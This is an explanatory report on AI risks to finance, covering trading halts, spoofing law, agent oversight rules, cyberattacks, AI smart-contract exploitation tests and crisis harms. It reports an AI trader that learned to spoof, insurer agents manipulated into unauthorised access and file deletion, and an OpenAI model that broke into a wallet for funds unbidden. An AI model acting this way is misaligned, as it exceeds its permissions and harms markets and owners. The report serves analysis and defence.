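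The case also gives some idea of how much damage a runaway trading program can do. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made more than half of the trades. Most of the companies were little known. Shares in one, Wizzard Software, rose from $3.50 to $14.76, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The losses nearly destroyed Knight, but the rest of the financial system kept working.

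### Price bands and circuit breakers

Exchanges limit how far prices can move in a short time. In the United States, each share has a price band based on its average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges do not allow trades outside it. For the largest companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

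A circuit breaker halts the whole market. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) and the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about*, the American thresholds depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
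| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

These thresholds took effect in 2013 and still apply. The old ones started at a 10% fall in the Dow, according to an SEC bulletin, so the Flash Crash, a fall of about 9%, did not trigger a halt. India and South Korea also have market-wide halts, contrary to Optiver's claim that Europe and the Asia-Pacific region have nothing similar. European exchanges generally pause trading in individual shares instead.

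Price bands and halts can stop a cascade of sales and give people time to check a rumour, but smaller distortions don't trigger them. The false report of explosions at the White House moved the index by only 0.93%, and the square-root law implies that the share purchases in the Jane Street case moved prices by even less.

Trading at night has had weaker protection. Several exchanges plan to offer overnight trading, and in 2026 the SEC approved price bands for it. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes bands of 20% above and below recent prices, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. For shares that closed at $1 or more, however, the band must be at least $3 on either side. That makes it wider than 20% for any of these shares priced below $15, and a $5 share could rise or fall by 60%. Many low-priced shares are in small companies, whose prices take the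 least money to move.

### Do halts calm a market?

The prospect of a trading halt may frighten people into selling before it begins. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and a fund needs cash today. If trading stops at 7%, the fund will have to wait and may get a worse price afterwards, so it sells now. If enough others do the same, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows that it can arise among rational investors, and that in the paper's model a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

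In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached both thresholds, the second only minutes after trading resumed. The same happened on 7 January, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, and the securities regulator acknowledged a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the threshold.

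Investors were selling partly because they were worried about China's currency and because a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The circuit breaker's badly chosen thresholds also contributed. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to hurry.

The American thresholds are further apart, and experience with them has been better. Trading halted on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, according to TD Ameritrade. The index did not reach the second threshold, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market, though exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. Still, the comparison with China suggests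 that the choice of thresholds matters more than whether a market has halts.

AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect because they can work out the advantage of selling early much faster than people can. They might also use the 15-minute pause to reconsider, but if they all misread the same news, they may not change their conclusion.

### Cancelling trades and catching the culprit

Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously wrong prices. The SEC thought their process for doing so after the Flash Crash was not clear enough, and the exchanges then adopted more precise rules. On the day of Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, so Knight bore most of its losses. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that the clear rules had given the market certainty and that trading pauses in individual stocks had limited the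 damage, according to the law firm CMS (2012).

Exchanges have a good reason to cancel few trades. During a crash, the market needs buyers, and people will hesitate to buy if they expect their bargains to be cancelled. But cancelling only trades at obviously wrong prices doesn't stop most manipulation, because a price that a manipulator has moved by 2% isn't obviously wrong.

Exchanges and regulators also search trading records for suspicious patterns, such as large orders that a trader repeatedly cancels after trading in the opposite direction. This can uncover manipulation that isn't visible in any single order, but it takes time. American authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, and India's regulator issued its order against Jane Street about a year and a half after the main day of trading it describes. Penalties may discourage a person who wants to keep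 the profits and stay out of prison, but they affect an AI only if its owner responds by changing its instructions, training or access.

### Who intended it?

To convict someone of spoofing in the United States, prosecutors must prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders when placing them. In the first criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, the programmer who wrote the futures trader Michael Coscia's program testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The jury convicted Coscia.

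A program that learns for itself may leave no such evidence. In David Byrd's experiment, described earlier, a program rewarded only for profit learned to spoof. If that happened in a real market, the owner could truthfully say she had asked only for profit, and the developer could truthfully say he had supplied only a general learning method. The program's records might show that it cancelled nearly all its large orders, but a court cannot punish a program, and the records would not prove what anyone intended.

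How much this matters depends on the country:

| | What a regulator must usually show | What a criminal prosecutor must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intent, or sometimes recklessness | Intent |
| European Union | That the trading gave, or was likely to give, a false or misleading signal | Intent, in a serious case |
| United Kingdom | The same as in the European Union | Intent to create the misleading impression |

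European and British regulators can therefore act against a firm whose program misleads the market, even if nobody planned it. This covers much of the harm a program can do without anyone planning it, but not all. The programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments made extra profit by placing small, genuine orders, which, unlike spoofing, did not give a false signal. Cartel law may not cover this either, because it generally requires an agreement or other contact between the firms.

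Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, proposed in 2018 that courts should demand less proof of intent when the owner gave an AI more independence or could not explain its decisions. The usual intent requirement would still protect an owner who closely supervised a transparent program. Another option is strict liability, which makes owners pay for any harm, however careful they were. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2016 that strict liability suits algorithmic trading poorly because even careful firms cannot prevent every error.

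A more practical approach is to punish firms for poor controls, as the SEC did in the Knight case. Nobody at Knight meant to send the orders, but the SEC found that the firm had "willfully" broken the market access rule and fined it $12 million. "Willfully" here means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. A regulator can use the same reasoning against a broker that lets an AI agent trade without adequate limits, and doesn't have to prove what the agent intended. But the rule applies to brokers, not to an investor who runs an agent at home, and the fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

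### New measures for AI agents

Rules specific to AI trading are still rare. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, but not trading. Older European and British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The US market access rule applies to an AI agent's orders as it does to any others.

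In January 2026, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators' "wait-and-see approach", and in April the regulators agreed to act, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. The market-wide kill switch that Sarah Breeden suggested in June would go further than existing rules, which she accepted "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also accepted that a person could not realistically supervise everything the agents do.

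A market-wide switch would be hard to design. If it stopped only AI agents, regulators would need to know immediately which orders came from them. The switch would also remove any agents that were buying, and in the Flash Crash prices fell further partly because automated traders withdrew. Stopping all trading avoids both problems, but circuit breakers already do that. A new switch would therefore be most useful if it could act before prices had fallen far, on evidence that particular models were faulty.

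The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has focused on how firms use their own AI. It published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and the final version on 15 October. The 12 practices cover topics such as the responsibilities of senior managers, testing, human oversight, security and reliance on outside suppliers.

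Under the FSB's draft advice on agents, firms may give each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs for its task. They may also forbid some actions, require human approval for payments above a certain value, and keep a record of the agent's steps. They should be able to shut an agent down or gradually reduce its independence. The FSB warns that people may approve whatever an agent recommends, and advises firms to investigate if nobody ever rejects a recommendation. The firm and its staff remain accountable regardless of who or what does the monitoring.

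Two examples show why AI is worth testing before use. A large bank postponed a new machine-learning model for its trading business after tests showed that it did not consistently outperform the old one and had learned from unrepresentative data. At a large life insurer, testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

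The practices are voluntary. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the FSB about the risks but asked that the practices and examples not become prescriptive rules (GFMA, July 2026). Careful firms will probably find the advice useful, but it does not bind careless ones, and it is not addressed to criminals or to private investors with their own agents. Even a firm that tests its agent thoroughly cannot know how it will behave when thousands of other agents react to the same news.

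Regulators are better placed to look across firms, and some now use AI to do so. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Kurshan and colleagues propose a more ambitious system with four layers. A control module beside each AI model would block forbidden behaviour within milliseconds, and the firm would supervise all its models together. Regulators' own agents would search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability, and independent auditors would check the results.

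The regulators' layer could detect a pattern that no single firm can see, such as fifty funds preparing to sell the same share, but it would require firms to share far more data. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied, independent monitors, partly because finance already depends on a few outside AI models. If a regulator's monitor used the same model as the traders it watched, one attack could compromise both.

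## Can an AI attack the software that finance runs on?

Trading halts and limits on order size protect a market from orders that arrive through the normal channels. An attacker who breaks into a bank's computers can avoid these protections, for example by sending payment requests that seem to come from the bank's own staff. A capable AI could help people do this, or perhaps do it alone. The harm would depend on which system failed and how long it took to repair.

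### What stops when a system fails

Even a simple share purchase passes through the computers of many firms. Suppose a pension fund buys $10 million of shares. A data vendor supplies the current price, the fund's broker sends the order to a stock exchange, and a clearing house guarantees the trade. The fund's bank sends the money over a payment network, often one that the central bank runs. Several of these firms may rent computers from the same cloud provider.

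The table is a rough guide to what would happen if one of these systems failed.

| System | For an hour | For a day | For a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Customers cannot use its cards or app | Wages and house purchases are late, and other banks run short of cash | Businesses that use the bank cannot pay staff or suppliers |
| Payment network | Payments wait in a queue | Most large payments in the country are late | Some firms stop delivering goods because customers cannot pay |
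| Stock exchange | Traders wait or use another exchange | Some investors who need cash have to borrow | Companies cannot easily raise money by selling shares |
| Clearing house | Trading continues, but confirmations are late | Brokers cut back because they are unsure what they owe | Trading in its markets largely stops |
| Cloud supplier | Many firms' apps and websites fail | Several banks miss payments at once | Firms without a second supplier can barely operate |
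| Data vendor | Some trading programs stop | Fewer people trade, and funds struggle to value their holdings | Most customers switch to a rival |

The last column is partly guesswork, because outages that long are very rare. Shorter ones have passed without a crisis. In February 2021, an operating error at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, interrupted payments between banks for several hours. In October 2020, a hardware fault stopped trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for a whole day, and the exchange reopened the next morning. In August 2020, attackers overwhelmed the New Zealand exchange's website, where companies publish their announcements, and the exchange halted trading on four days in a row.

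### How one bank's outage spreads

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimates how a successful attack on one large American bank would affect the others. It uses records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large payments. In its main scenario, one of the five most active banks can receive payments but cannot send any for a full day.

Suppose a smaller bank starts the day with $15 billion in its account at the Federal Reserve. It normally pays the large bank $10 billion and gets $10 billion back. On the day of the attack, it pays $10 billion and gets nothing back, so it ends the day with $5 billion. The large bank still owes it $10 billion, but the smaller bank may be unable to make its own payments the next morning. Eisenbach and colleagues counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day far below their usual level.

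On average, the attack impaired only 6% of the other institutions, but these included some very large ones and together held 38% of the other banks' assets. In the journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) lowered the 38% estimate to 31%. An attack on a supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks impaired banks holding 60% of assets on average.

Attacks on the worst days of the year for the whole system did about 11% more damage than attacks on a typical day, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank added another 38%. A capable AI could help an attacker choose the date, though finding the best one would require private payment data.

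An attacker might not need to reach a large bank. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 9% of days, there was a group of small American banks, each with less than $10 billion of assets, that would impair at least one of the largest institutions if they all stopped sending payments. When they included banks with up to $50 billion, the figure rose to 40% of days. Breaking into many small banks at once would take a lot of repetitive work, which is less of an obstacle for an AI that can run many copies of itself.

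Other banks could make things worse by holding on to their cash. This would barely increase the number of impaired banks, but the payments they withheld could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP.

These estimates assume a successful attack and don't measure how likely one is. They also leave out most of what the authorities would do. The Federal Reserve can lend to banks that are short of cash, and the estimates suggest how much it might have to lend. The total shortfall was $122 billion on the first day and reached $1 trillion by the fifth day, or about 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. If the bank repaired the damage overnight, the loss would probably be contained, but an attack that lasted a week could become a systemic crisis.

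### What attackers have achieved so far

In February 2016, thieves sent 35 false payment requests in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, asking for $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Five requests, totaling $101 million, went through. A bank handling one of them, for $20 million, noticed that the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and Bangladesh got that money back. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, and Bangladesh later recovered only part of it. An AI would probably not make that spelling mistake, but the New York Fed held up the other 30 requests for different reasons.

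Two attacks in 2023 used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January, criminals attacked ION, which supplies brokers with software for processing derivatives trades. The attack affected 42 of ION's customers, some of whom had to process trades by hand. The American futures regulator could not get reliable figures from some brokers, so its weekly report on traders' positions came out weeks late.

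In November, an attack disrupted the American brokerage of ICBC, a Chinese bank that is the world's largest by assets. The brokerage could not settle some of its trades in US government bonds normally. It briefly owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled those trades, and its parent company had to put in more money. The rest of the bond market kept working.

In each case, people limited the damage by questioning a payment, processing trades on paper or lending to a firm in trouble. These remedies work best when only a few firms need them.

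### Programs that hold money

Cryptocurrency gives an attacker a more direct route, because the programs themselves hold the money. A smart contract is a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers share. The code is often public, and no employee approves each payment. If the code contains a mistake, whoever finds it can take the money, and no bank can reverse the transfer. In November 2025, a thief used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from users of Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies.

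Smart contracts also make it easy to measure what an AI could steal, because researchers can copy a blockchain and let the AI try to steal from the copy. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in a project with the AI company Anthropic, which published the results in December 2025. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May with newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public because it was so good at attacking software.

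| Models | Contracts | Robbed in simulation | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models from several companies | 405 that people had robbed between 2020 and 2025 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| The three best of those models | 34 that people had robbed after the models' training data ended | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2,849 recent ones with no known flaw | 2 | $3,694 |
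| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 from thefts reported in 2026 | 12 | $35 million |

The models may have been trained on accounts of some of the 405 thefts, so the test in the next row is fairer. Its total depends heavily on luck, because the amount stolen depends mostly on how much each contract happens to hold, and two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the money. This also makes the $35 million and the $4.6 million hard to compare. But Mythos Preview stole from every contract in its test and took about 75% more money than the next-best model.

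Only the test on 2,849 contracts shows whether an attacker could make a profit without knowing in advance which contracts had flaws. Running GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476 and left a profit of $218. Xiao and colleagues had left out contracts with less than $1,000 available to trade, where searching would have been wasted effort. The models tested are now more than a year old. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical amount of text a model had to process for each successful attack fell by about 70%, so the same search would probably earn more today.

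One of the two new flaws was in a function that was supposed only to show users what they would earn from a transaction, but it credited them with extra tokens every time they used it.

### Real thefts and the role of AI

In February 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) notes that the FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about four times as much from Binance, the largest exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the same group, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

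Binance said the thieves who robbed it had spent months getting into its engineers' computers, using fake job interviews and a tampered download, and had used one of its internal AI tools to get further. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) and Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) both report this account. In this account, people decided to steal and used the AI as a tool. The case shows a risk of giving internal AI agents wide access, because an intruder may be able to use that access too.

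Nobody can simply cancel a cryptocurrency transfer, but some of the stolen money could still be frozen or seized. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, reported that Binance had frozen about $3 billion by the next day. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) later put the figure at $2.85 billion. Two weeks after the theft, the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). Binance promised to cover all losses and said it had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October. It suspended withdrawals and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, but the loss was contained, even though it was more than 60 times what the thieves got from Bangladesh.

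In June, an OpenAI research model came closer to stealing on its own initiative. It needed test tokens to complete a task and could not find any, so it tried common recovery phrases, which serve as passwords for crypto wallets, until it found a poorly protected wallet with funds it could use. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) adds that the model considered the ethics before it went ahead. OpenAI describes the wallet as a test wallet, so the incident may not have cost anyone money. It is still a small example of misalignment, because nobody had told the model to break in.

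### How the authorities responded to Mythos

Mythos Preview alarmed financial officials as soon as Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. Members of Parliament complained that the finance ministry had still not used its powers to bring cloud and AI companies under financial supervision. A minister replied that the government expected to choose the first firms to supervise by the end of the year.

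In May, the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the finance ministry set out practical steps financial firms should take to prepare. Bank deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that this gave "only limited comfort". Important British financial institutions and software suppliers were using the latest models to search their own systems and were finding many flaws to fix. Energy and telecoms companies had to fix theirs too, because banks depend on them.

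Fixing flaws creates two further problems. Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch, the update that corrects it, so a firm that installs the patch late may be in more danger than before. A patch can also cause an outage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Breeden wanted authorities to assume that several firms were more likely to fail at once.

Anthropic gave firms some time, but perhaps not much, by not releasing Mythos Preview to the public. Breeden estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by four to eight months. By that estimate, downloadable models should have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and December.

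In June, leaders of the G7, a group of large rich economies, asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks with banks and technology companies. They also asked the group's cyber experts to share more information. In August, Bailey told the wider G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Most of these steps were requests, advice or warnings, and whether they make banks safer depends on how quickly the banks act.

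### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most attacks exploit mistakes in one company's software, but a weakness in cryptography could expose many companies at once. Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If criminals could forge a bank's digital signature, they could send payment requests that looked genuine.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the American government before making the announcement. They have not named the algorithms and do not plan to publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which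 is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

Three American agencies had reached a similar judgement on 2 December, when they said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). Both judgements can be right, though Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, treated them as a disagreement. The NSA protects military secrets that must stay secret for decades, and it warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

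An attack can expose a serious weakness in an encryption algorithm and still be too slow to break it in practice. Suppose that reading a message without the key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and a new attack reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack is hundreds of millions of times faster, and cryptographers would call it a serious weakness. But a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The day after the agencies' warning, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). Outsiders don't know which algorithms the new attacks target or how much they improve on earlier ones, so they cannot tell how close the attacks come to breaking encryption.

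The two companies' actions may be more informative than their descriptions of the risk. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June gives American government agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. Banks with many old systems could struggle to match the companies' pace.

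Cryptocurrencies may find it harder than banks to replace their signature methods. A bank can order its staff to make the change, but Bitcoin has no owner who can give that order, so its users would have to agree on it. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, though it did not say anyone had broken them. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with signatures based on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether their findings affect these signatures.

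### What defenders can do

Companies can use the same AI models to find flaws before criminals do. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the signatories expected more attacks and more complicated ones, but thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

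The smart-contract tests suggest that defenders can have a cost advantage. Running GPT-5 on one contract cost $1.22 on average, which is all a developer pays to check her own. An attacker had to search many sound contracts to find a flawed one, which brought the cost to $1,738 per flaw. The developer can also check the code before it holds any money. A clean result doesn't prove that the contract is safe, because a better model may find a flaw that this one missed.

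But a warning only helps if somebody acts on it. When Xiao and colleagues found the function that gave away tokens, they wrote to its developers and got no reply. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other faulty contract, and four days later a thief took about $1,000 from it. Banks are easier to contact, and regulators can force them to respond.

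Cryptography may also benefit, because the switch to post-quantum methods is already under way. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had helped weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no working systems relied on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work, because people can still reject a weak method before they depend on it. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that such methods rely on.

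If an attack succeeds, a bank can often restore its records. Suppose an attacker changes a customer's balance from $5,000 to zero on Monday and the bank notices on Tuesday. The bank can load Sunday's copy of its records and add Monday's genuine transactions. But if the attacker has been making small changes for six months, the bank must first work out which copies are correct. In a 2020 IBM report cited by Eisenbach and colleagues, financial firms took more than half a year, on average, to notice a breach.

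Restoring records doesn't bring back money that has already left, and other banks may run short of cash while they wait. Breeden has therefore asked whether important firms should have to keep separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from empty machines. She also suggested that one bank could take over another's basic services during an outage, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. That would let customers keep paying for food and rent while their bank worked out which records to trust.

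## When does a market loss become serious harm to people?

People can lose their jobs in a financial crisis even if every bank's computers keep working, while other crises can pass without most people noticing. The harm depends more on who has borrowed money and whether lenders stop lending than on how far prices fall. AI did not cause any of the three crises in the table, but a crash caused by AI would harm people in the same ways.

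| | October 1987 | September 2022 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices | American shares, about 20% in a day | Long-term UK government bonds, roughly 14–20% in days | American shares, 57% in 17 months; homes, about 30% in three years |
| Who had borrowed | Traders in futures | Funds that invest for pension schemes | Households, banks and other lenders |
| Credit and payments | Some payments hours late, but banks kept lending | Bond trading seized up, and some mortgage offers disappeared | Lenders cut off households and firms |
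| Official response | Central bank promised money and urged banks to lend | Central bank bought bonds for 13 working days | Years of emergency loans, guarantees and low interest rates |
| Lasting damage | Little outside finance | Losses for some pension schemes | Deep recession, with 10% unemployment |

### Why two crises faded

On the morning after the 1987 crash, the main danger was that traders would not be able to pay each other. According to *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006), the clearing house of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange demanded about ten times the usual amount from members whose positions had lost value. It had to collect this money before it paid the members with gains. By noon two members were still waiting for their money, and a false rumour spread that the exchange could not pay. A computer fault also disrupted payments between banks in New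 York and Chicago for two and a half hours.

Before trading began, the Federal Reserve had promised to supply money to the financial system. It pushed short-term interest rates down, and its officials called the big New York banks to ask them to keep lending to brokers. Citicorp's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with the usual $200–400 million. Carlson thinks that trading would probably have broken down without such loans. The American economy kept growing until the next recession began in 1990.

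In 2022, the borrowers were liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy British government bonds (gilts) with pension schemes' money and borrowed money. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives a simple example. A pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into a fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, they are worth £120, exactly what the fund owes, and the scheme's £30 is gone. The scheme could put some of its other £70 into the fund, but its trustees may take too long to approve the transfer, in which case the fund sells gilts instead.

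The real funds had borrowed less than this, but they sold about £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the government announced a large budget giveaway. Pinter and colleagues compared gilts the funds held in large amounts with similar gilts they held less of. They estimated that the forced sales lowered prices by about 7%, roughly half the total fall. Their working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), gives a figure of about 10%.

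The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying gilts. According to Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, the Bank first considered lending through banks, but the funds needed to reduce their debts, so more loans would not have helped. It offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts but paid only low prices, so it bought £19.3 billion. It had sold them all by 12 January 2023. Creating money to buy bonds can worsen inflation, which was already above 10%, but Bandera and Stevens (2024), in *Stable gilts and stable prices*, found that the purchases did not materially weaken the Bank's efforts to reduce inflation.

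The lasting cost is uncertain. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told Parliament that he had no figure for pension schemes' losses because of the way schemes keep their accounts, according to Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold £23bn of gilts during market turmoil*. When interest rates rise, a scheme's bonds lose value, but the estimated amount it needs today to cover future pensions also falls. A scheme's accounts can therefore improve even if it sells bonds at a very low price.

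### Why 2008 did not

The 2008 crisis damaged the lenders themselves. American output fell by 4.3% and unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession*. In Brookings' *Financial panic and credit disruptions in the 2007-09 crisis*, Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve at the time, blames much of this on panic. Banks and other lenders had financed themselves with short-term loans from large investors. When those investors panicked over bad mortgages, they refused to renew the loans, and the lenders had to sell assets and stop lending. Even people with good credit then found it harder to borrow for a car or a business.

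The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi put more weight on household debt. They argue that families who had borrowed heavily against their homes cut spending when house prices fell, and would have done so even without a panic. Bernanke tested the two explanations by checking which financial data best predicted the fall in output and employment. Measures of panic predicted the steep decline, while measures of housing and bank losses did not. He accepts that falling house prices started the panic, and that his method may miss the effect of household debt because it builds up slowly.

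Estimates of how many jobs the credit shortage destroyed also differ. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich compared firms whose banks were healthy with firms whose banks were not. In an article for LSE (2014), he estimated that the loss of credit caused between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium firms in the year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Mehrotra and Sergeyev (2021), in *Financial shocks, firm credit and the Great Recession*, put the share at no more than 18% of the fall in employment across the whole economy. Large firms can borrow from more places, which may explain part of the gap. American employers cut nearly nine million jobs, so even 18% would be about 1.5 million.

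### From prices to wages and food

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and bonds, financed by $95 billion from depositors and investors and $5 billion from its owners. A crash reduces the value of its bonds by $6 billion, so it now owes more than it owns. Investors withdraw their money, and the bank stops making loans. One customer, a food wholesaler, borrows every month to pay farmers and drivers before the supermarkets pay it. Without the loan, it pays wages late and can't pay some farmers. Another customer imports diesel. The foreign seller wants a bank's promise of payment before the ship sails, and no longer trusts this bank's.

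Governments and central banks can intervene at each step:

| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Falling prices force indebted funds to sell | The central bank buys the asset or lends against it |
| A lender fails, or people fear that it will | Deposit insurance, central bank loans or new capital from the government |
| Other lenders refuse to lend | Cheap central bank money and government guarantees |
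| Employers cannot pay wages | Emergency loans to employers, and benefits for people who lose their jobs |
| Sellers of food and fuel stop shipping | Government guarantees of payment, and public stocks |

Suspending trading helps only with forced sales, and only if somebody uses the time to find money, because a fund whose lender has demanded repayment still owes the money while the market is closed. Around midday on the day after the 1987 crash, two Chicago exchanges suspended trading in contracts linked to share indexes. Share prices rose during the suspension and fell again when trading resumed about an hour later.

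In the United States, deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most people have no reason to rush to withdraw their savings. It did little to stop the 2008 run because most of the money withdrawn belonged to large investors without this protection. An AI agent managing a company's cash would also usually hold more than the insurance covers, so it would have good reason to withdraw early.

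The later steps are slower and give governments more time to respond, but help may come too late for a firm that is about to close. These later steps also hurt people who had nothing to do with the market. *Impact of the 2008 Economic and Financial Crisis on Child Health*, a review of 22 studies, linked higher food prices to worse nutrition in poor families around the world.

### Did people die because of the 2008 crisis?

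In the United States, the recession seems to have reduced deaths overall. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, divided the country into 741 local job markets and compared places where unemployment rose sharply with places where it rose less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate, and the effect lasted at least ten years. About three-quarters of the people whose deaths were averted were 65 or older, and few of them had lost a job. Cleaner air, from less industry and traffic, explains at least a fifth of the fall and possibly all of it.

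Losing a job is still dangerous for the person who loses it. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter followed men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. The men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10–15% higher two decades later.

Both findings can be true, because a town's total deaths can fall even as more of the people who lost their jobs die. Suppose 1,000 people die each year in a town of 100,000, and 2,000 workers lose their jobs, six of whom would normally have died that year. If their death rate doubles, six more of them die. If the town's total deaths still fall by 2.3%, or 23, there must be 29 fewer deaths among everyone else.

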